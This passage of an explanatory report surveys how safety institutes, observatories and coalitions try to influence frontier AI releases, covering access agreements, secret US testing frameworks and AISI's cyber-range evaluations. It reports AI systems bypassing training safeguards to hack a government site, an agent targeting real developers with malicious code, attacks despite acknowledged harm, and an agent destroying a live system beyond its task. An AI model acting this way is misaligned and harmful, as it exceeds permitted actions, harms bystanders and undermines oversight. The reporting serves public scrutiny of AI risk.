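# Safety institutes, AI observatories and democratic coalitions: how public institutions try to steer frontier AI

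## What the institutions are and which decisions they try to influence

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In most of the world, the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, decide when to train them, who may use them and when to withdraw them. Since 2023, governments and citizens have been trying to influence those decisions, mainly through three kinds of institution: state institutes that test models, observatories that track the field as a whole, and coalitions that press for rules. Most of these bodies cannot order a company to do anything, so their practical problem is getting their findings about a model to affect whether it is released, restricted, delayed or withdrawn.

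Governments have shared a definition of frontier AI since November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", plus some narrower systems that could cause harm. The definition sets no threshold for test scores or computing power, so the frontier moves whenever a company builds a more capable model. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now far behind it.

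Frontier models are also general-purpose, so one that writes good software can usually find security flaws in other people's software too. A company that wants to sell the first ability and hold back the second has to add safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring intended to block dangerous help or actions.

### The decisions in a model's life

The first decision is whether to train a model. A company commits computing power and data to a run that may last months, and nobody knows exactly what the resulting model will be able to do. Its staff then use the model internally to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. The company may then release it to chosen customers or testers, and later to the general public. After that, it keeps changing the product by adding tools, retraining the model, and tightening or loosening the safeguards. The last decision is whether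 to withdraw the model.

AI models can cause harm well before general release, the stage that public debate tends to focus on. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A government check that began only at release would have missed this.

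A company cannot fully withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work, because people can keep running the copies they have downloaded. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so it can stop offering the file but cannot take back those copies. Open models also weaken other companies' decisions to hold a model back. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a company that keeps a dangerous model private gives the world several months before open models have similar abilities.

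By default, the company makes every one of these decisions. The Bletchley governments accepted this when they gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and American guidance from October 2026 is still based on the same default. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), three US agencies issued voluntary advice that organisations should assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and begin only once their own leadership is satisfied.

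Companies also produce most of the evidence about safety, and they usually choose who tests their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen, since government institutes also test some models.

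By default, companies decide whether to release their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the think tank CEPA, recounts that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release and gave access to the British institute, the only body outside the United States to get any. Within a week, the institute published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The warning gave other governments a great deal of information, but Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back.

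### Three kinds of institution

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, usually without any power to regulate. The best-known example, Britain's, began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both names are abbreviated AISI. It is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions.

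An AI observatory collects and publishes evidence on the whole field (capabilities, computing power, incidents, policies) instead of testing one model before release. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs one called the Loss of Control Observatory. Its researchers look for scheming, deception and similar behaviour in conversations with AI systems that users have posted publicly. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) credit the observatory with documenting hundreds of incidents, which they treat as precursors rather than confirmed cases of AI escaping human control.

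The argument for observatories is that laboratory tests cannot reproduce every situation that arises once people use a model. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, staff gave it a routine bug to fix, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system, and the service went down for 13 hours.

The third kind of institution is the democratic coalition, which can mean an alliance of governments that coordinate their AI rules, testing or resources. The G7, a group of rich democracies, has an AI safety project led by Japan. But many intergovernmental efforts also include countries that are not democracies. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all attended the Bletchley summit.

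"Democratic coalition" can also mean a coalition inside a country, of citizens, campaign groups, unions, experts, legislators or litigants. American protests against data centres in 2026 are an imperfect example. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that worries about utility bills and noise drive most of them, more than fear of the models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar addresses the models more directly. It would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at every mental task.

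### Information, pressure and authority

These bodies can affect a company's decision through information, pressure or authority. Information is knowledge of what a model can do. Pressure means making a choice harmful to the company, through lost customers, bad publicity, lawsuits or votes. Authority is the legal power to make the decision, or to punish a company that decides wrongly.

Information alone can be enough when the company wants to act on it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and according to CEPA, OpenAI fixed them all before the release. That is about the best outcome an institute without legal powers can hope for, and it depended on OpenAI both giving the testers access and fixing what they found. A company can also refuse access, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*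 (2026) points out that no British rule then requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.

Public pressure is a looser form of influence. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79% of Americans ranked AI safety above having frontier models. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes how, after a run of alarming incidents, the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026 on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight. Public worry did get promises from the companies. But in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that President Trump had asked for "tremendous self-policing" and that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

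Few of these institutions have authority over companies. The clearest exception is the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The OECD.AI article *AI Safety Institutes* noted in 2024 that the office can request information from companies and apply sanctions.

The British institute has a lot of information and can create some pressure by publishing it, but it has no authority. It advises people who do have authority, and it can do so in public. On 30 November 2026, for example, its directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The members of a coalition of governments, by contrast, can pass laws. Citizens mostly rely on pressure, and can exercise authority only through a court, a legislature or an election.

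### How the institutes began

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up earlier in 2023. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the new institute on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The founding paper gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers argued that a state body had to do some of this work because tests that involve national security require secret knowledge, and because outsiders could not verify companies' tests of their own systems.

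The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its work leaned towards standards from the start. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists tasks that include developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers.

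Japan, Canada and Singapore had set up institutes by mid-2024, and that year the institutes formed an international network. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China followed. In August 2025 Kenya was the network's only African member, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposed an institute for the whole continent.

### The renamings

In 2025 both founding institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute did so first, on 14 February, when the technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It also said the institute would not focus on bias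 or freedom of speech.

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but this is hard to reconcile with its founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the move as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security.

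AISI's focus narrowed, but less than its new name suggests. Ten days after Munich, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with both (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI has also continued to study how well chatbots persuade people, a subject from the original list of social harms.

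On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less unchanged. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

Each reading fits a different part of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also gave it new tasks: assessing the AI of rival countries, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in it, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

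In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and by mid-October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly identical to the June 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

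Changes in who runs the centre probably matter more than this second renaming. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Burke reported in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will now influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more authority and money. Some of its work is still public, since NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

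The United States has a larger AI industry than Britain but spends less on its institute. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget by Burke's figures. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million. Even so, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder.

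### Five bodies compared

The safety institutes differ in their institutional home and in what they are allowed to do.

| Place | Body | Type | Legal power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Research directorate inside a ministry | None |
| US | CAISI, since autumn 2026 CAISSI | Testing and standards centre inside NIST | None; works by voluntary agreement |
| EU | AI Office, with its AI Safety Unit | Regulator that also evaluates models | Can request information and apply sanctions |
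| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Technical institute inside a public IT agency | None |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, formed in February 2025 | None of its own |

The last column covers only the body in each row, and the state behind it may have more power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) records that China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services before it had anything like a safety institute. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) assigned the building of a classified benchmarking process to a group of departments that includes the Treasury and, through the National Security Agency, the Department of War. The order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

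## How institutes obtain access to models and how they lose it

Neither the British nor the American institute can demand access to unreleased models. Companies share them voluntarily and can stop at any time. In September 2026 it emerged that the US government had asked companies to stop sharing with AISI, and Britain could do little except lobby.

### What an access agreement covers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs in 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though this leaves out Meta. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

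The arrangement was fragile on the government's side too. In May CAISI had no permanent basis in law, because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would give it one. It had also recently lost its director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his connection to Anthropic worried White House officials.

An agreement has to settle which version of a model the testers get, and when. Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, saving copies called checkpoints. Testing an early checkpoint gives the company time to fix what the testers find, but the finished product may be more capable. AISI saw such a change in spring 2026, when it tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a month apart. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer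 one was the first model to get through a simulated network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Repeated access solves much of this problem, and AISI has sometimes had it. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But the version that testers see can still differ from the one that customers get. After AISI published alarming results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. That is a fair point about the product, but stricter safeguards do not make the underlying model less capable.

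Testers often want safeguards removed because they need to know what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. CAISI says developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers the companies use to block dangerous requests as they arrive. This is a bigger concession than early access, since ordinary customers never get a version without safeguards.

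Access to an unguarded model is also riskier to grant. During those July tests, a Mythos 5 agent targeted two real software developers, mistaking them for part of the exercise, and tried to get malicious code accepted into a real project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one developer refused the code, that AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert, and that it found no resulting harm. A company that lends out an unguarded model therefore has to worry about the security of the institute's computers.

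CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons or government networks. The companies also have secrets to protect. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The results go first to people inside government. In the United States, specialists from several agencies can join CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. In Britain, AISI gave the prime minister, Andy Burnham, its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before publishing them on 1 December 2026. By then he had said publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control.

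The two institutes differ most in what they make public. AISI has published technical reports on named models, including an account of its own July incident. When CAISI announced its agreements, it promised information-sharing and voluntary product improvements but did not promise to publish results. A CAISI evaluation can therefore lead a company to change its model without the public learning that there was a problem.

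### The June 2026 order and its testing framework

CAISI's agreements give the US government early access to models. President Trump created another route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order's testing scheme covers only what models can do in cyberattacks and leaves out the biological and chemical dangers that CAISI also tests for.

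The process starts with classified tests. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model in development meets that standard. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model next.

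Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model even with trusted partners. Press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. A review tied to public release would never have applied to a model like Mythos, which Anthropic has only ever offered to selected organisations.

Officials had 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. They said they had met the deadline, and White House staff presented the framework to companies on 4 August. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details. The framework was still secret on 10 September.

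Some of its contents are now public anyway. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the tests measure how well a model can carry out attacks. They cover only the most advanced American models, and Semafor reported that they were expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. Outsiders still do not know what score makes a model "covered", or what officials ask of a company whose model reaches that score.

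The order sets no formal penalty for companies that decline, and it states that nothing in its testing section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Companies also do not have to disclose whether they took part.

But the large companies had good reason to cooperate. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used separate powers to block foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had taken both offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". A company that has just seen a rival take models offline after government action is unlikely to feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

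Smaller developers that officials did not brief have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules they have not read. Critics have warned that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026). The complaint is reasonable, because the framework also covers who gets early access to other companies' models.

The best case for the secrecy comes from Semafor's *View* column, which argues that the framework exists mainly to give the US government early warning of what is coming. Such knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. But groups from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to release the framework, warning that secrecy would reduce public trust. The case for secrecy holds for the test questions and scores, but it is much weaker for the rules of the process, such as what follows a bad result, because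 publishing those would not help anyone break into a computer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". This is some evidence that the framework was operating by then, though OpenAI has an interest in good relations with the reviewers.

### How Britain lost access and regained some of it

AISI's early access to Mythos in spring 2026 set it apart from its European counterparts. Politico surveyed eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe and found that only the German one had opened talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had not been able to test the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos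 and its sister model Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners and did not give it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Bloomberg reported that the company had given AISI no explanation.

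The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week. AISI had therefore lost access to one company's model but still had access to a direct competitor's.

Members of Parliament had their own trouble getting access to AISI. On 7 September Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed a meeting request for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Byrne's complaint was not about Mythos, but it shows that the committee also depended on the institute's cooperation to get evidence.

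In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Anthropic's latest model. He cited the test of GPT-6 Astra and wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models" that mark jumps in capability across the industry. Ministers had been claiming more. Westminster Brief records that in May one told Parliament that AISI engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

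Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Washington explained that it wanted to check the models and secure American systems before partners got access. Mint quotes a senior official as saying that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily contradict that claim, since OpenAI also submitted the model for American review, possibly before AISI received it.

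American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, but AISI still did not have it by late September. The American position makes some sense, because if a model can find unknown flaws in government networks, officials will want to fix theirs before more people can use it. But this explains a delay better than it explains why American organisations had the model and AISI did not.

The British government avoided criticising Washington. In a statement carried by Business Standard, it called Britain a world leader in AI security and said AISI was working closely with the US government and the companies. It added that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that AISI play a leading part in international AI safety.

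The US government withdrew its request about two and a half weeks later. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that AISI would keep its early access. The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) repeats the Telegraph's report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was very confident that AISI would be able to test the newest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

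There is stronger evidence that access has resumed at OpenAI than at Anthropic. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November and published the results on 1 December. In October AISI published further research on Anthropic's Mythos 5, but that was an older model. In September neither Anthropic nor the British government would say whether AISI would eventually get access to Mythos 5.1, and Narayan did not name particular models in the October promise.

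### Money and staff

Although AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, the White House could decide when Britain got access to a model because the companies are American and subject to American law.

Money matters more once an institute has the model, and most of the difficulty is in building good tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's hardest simulated company network cost $168, but AISI needed help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to build that network. AISI's staff had expected the test to last for months, but the new models beat it as soon as AISI tried them. The institute now has to pay skilled people to design a harder test, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

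The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. They know how frontier models work and whom to call when a test goes wrong. But hiring them invites suspicion about their loyalties, and giving up a financial stake does not always remove it. Burns gave up shares in Anthropic to run CAISI and still lost the job within days.

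### Does dependence on goodwill lead to capture?

A public body is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. Critics argue that AISI has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies because it needs their models to do its work. It might go easy on a company in a report or delay bad news until after a launch. Staff who hope to work in the industry again would have another reason to be lenient.

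Critics have also pointed to more senior moves between government and the companies. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked ministers how they had assessed the conflict of interest when Matt Clifford took a senior job at Anthropic. Clifford was then chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research, and soon resigned. Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on such moves. Their questions were about ARIA, so they are weak evidence about AISI, but Anthropic was recruiting from the upper levels of British science policy while deciding whether to share models with a British institute.

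AISI's publications are the best evidence against capture. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the government announced that access would continue, AISI published a study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but the problems were particularly prominent in Anthropic's. An institute trying to please Anthropic would have had good reason to withhold the paper.

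This evidence does not rule out a milder form of capture. Readers can judge the reports AISI publishes, but they cannot know which tests it did not ask to run or which models it did not press a company to share. In the letter to Parliament, for example, De Zoete, as director, had to explain a missing model while staying on good terms with the company that had withheld it, and wrote about trusted relationships. The letter may have honestly described how AISI works, but a captured institute could have written the same thing.

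AISI's defenders can reply that trust gave the institute access to models it had no right to see under British law. In April 2026, AISI had already published test results for Mythos, while the European Commission would not say whether its AI Office had access to the model. If AISI had insisted on a legal right to access before starting work, it would have tested only commercially available models in its first three years.

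I find this reply convincing about the past, though it is less reassuring about the future.

Anthropic left AISI out in September after a request from a foreign government, which AISI could not have prevented by treating the company well. British ministers had already had a chance to make access more secure. In July 2025 an MP asked whether they planned to give AISI statutory powers, and the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A legal right to test models would have made it harder for Anthropic to exclude AISI without an explanation. It would also have left the company with a demand from London and a conflicting request from Washington, and the US government had shut off two of the company's models only three months earlier.

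## How an institute tests a model and what the result can support

An institute can test a model's capabilities, its safeguards or its tendencies. A capability test measures the most the model can do. Testers who worry about hacking, for example, give it a network to break into and switch off whatever would make it refuse. In a safeguards test, they leave the refusals and filters on and try to get past them. A test of tendencies examines how the model tends to behave when several actions are open to it. Testers give it an ordinary job along with a chance to lie, cheat or exceed its instructions, and watch what it does.

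If testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards, the company can often patch it before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's biological-weapons safeguards. A dangerous capability is much harder to remove because it usually comes from the same general skill that customers pay for, so the company has to decide whether stronger safeguards are enough or whether to limit who can use the model. Bad tendencies are even harder to act on, partly because there is no agreed way to measure them.

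### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the method the institute's staff worked out in their first year. They begin with risk modelling, which means tracing how an ability they can measure, such as skill at certain kinds of coding, could lead to a harm they fear, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Without this step, nobody can say whether a high score indicates danger.

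The path also determines whom testers should imitate. If they are worried about an inexperienced criminal, their prompts should be clumsy, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. If they are worried about a well-funded group, they should put much more work into getting the model to perform well. They also need to test every part of the path where a model could help. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one is poor evidence about the others.

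Some tasks are too dangerous to test directly, such as having people make a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers instead use harmless tasks that demand similar skills, and work with specialists to check that the substitutes are close enough. For hacking, a common substitute is a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an attack does no harm.

AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models beat in late 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research zones and automated protection. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the test was meant to find out whether a model could discover and use a way through by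 itself.

An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company, and the designers planted a route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, which makes a success more impressive. But a failure would have been harder to interpret, because AISI could not be certain that a way through existed until a model found one.

A test result is most useful for a decision if someone has said beforehand what score would matter. AISI's long-term aim was to attach a set of tests to each capability threshold and define in advance which results would cross it. Companies have also written their own thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy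 comes close to testing the second condition, since AISI gave the models an objective and no hints.

Cyber ranges are slow to build, and institutes also use methods that take less work. The easiest is a large set of questions that software can put to the model, with another AI model grading the answers. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model, takes more time. The specialists may work through the steps of a set scenario or pursue a broad goal such as "make a lot of money", and they usually try each scenario only once.

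Uplift studies give the most direct evidence about misuse. Some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others with ordinary tools such as internet search, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. These studies matter most in biology, where models already know a great deal. techUK, a British technology trade association, summarised AISI's published findings as showing knowledge of chemistry and biology well beyond PhD level. But a model that answers questions well may not enable a beginner to do the laboratory work. An uplift study comes much closer to testing this, but takes so long to design and run that AISI cannot do one for every danger.

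### Bringing out what a model can do

A model that gets a bare question and no tools often performs well below its best. Elicitation is the work of closing that gap. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, and remove or break its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it act repeatedly on what it finds. But if testers tune the set-up on the tasks they later score, the model will look better than it is, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

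AISI therefore asks a company for a "helpful only" version of its model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, along with control over the other safeguards and a way to fine-tune the model. It also asks for regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, who have the most experience getting the model to perform well.

Testers also have to protect this material. AISI splits its staff into groups with different levels of access and uses code names for companies and individual testing exercises. After the July 2026 incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers, AISI also had to change the tests.

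Until then, AISI had given agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which was a sensible precaution but removed a tool that real attackers have.

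### The Zero Energy result

AISI repeats its tests because a language model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Scoring was simple on Zero Energy because a model passed if it recovered a particular administrator credential from the research zone. Open-ended written answers are harder to score, so AISI has experts write the marking scheme and compares the automatic grader's scores with those of human experts.

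Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs in AISI's tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

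Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra has a high success rate under these conditions. If its true rate were below about 78%, it would complete all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. The equivalent figure for GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs is 76%. The success counts therefore cannot separate the two models, though the newer one took a little over a third as long. They also cannot show further improvement, because both models already scored 100%.

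AISI compared the Astra models with an earlier model. Depending on the risk, testers can instead compare a model with human experts or beginners. A comparison between models shows how fast hacking ability is improving, but not whether the latest model is better at hacking than a skilled human team.

The choice of tasks can also change how large the improvement looks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that on short individual challenges simulating network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, which made the improvement look small. But on Zero Energy, which required a long chain of decisions, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

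### What the result supports

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

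A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI described this as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. It plans to test models from both outside and inside the network in the next version.

Other conditions probably held the models back. They had no internet access and no human guidance, and AISI thinks better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description fits the models' skill once they are inside a network like this one. It fits less well for breaking into a company from the outside, because the setup error let the models skip part of that task.

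The absence of human defenders may matter even more. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so the newer model's gains in other areas did not extend to evasion.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also expected open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

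People who run networks can therefore act on the result. Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch flaws within hours. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI also said the result supported OpenAI's view that both models met its Critical threshold. But AISI published the result only after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public and most politicians could not have used it to argue about that release.

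### Testing the safeguards

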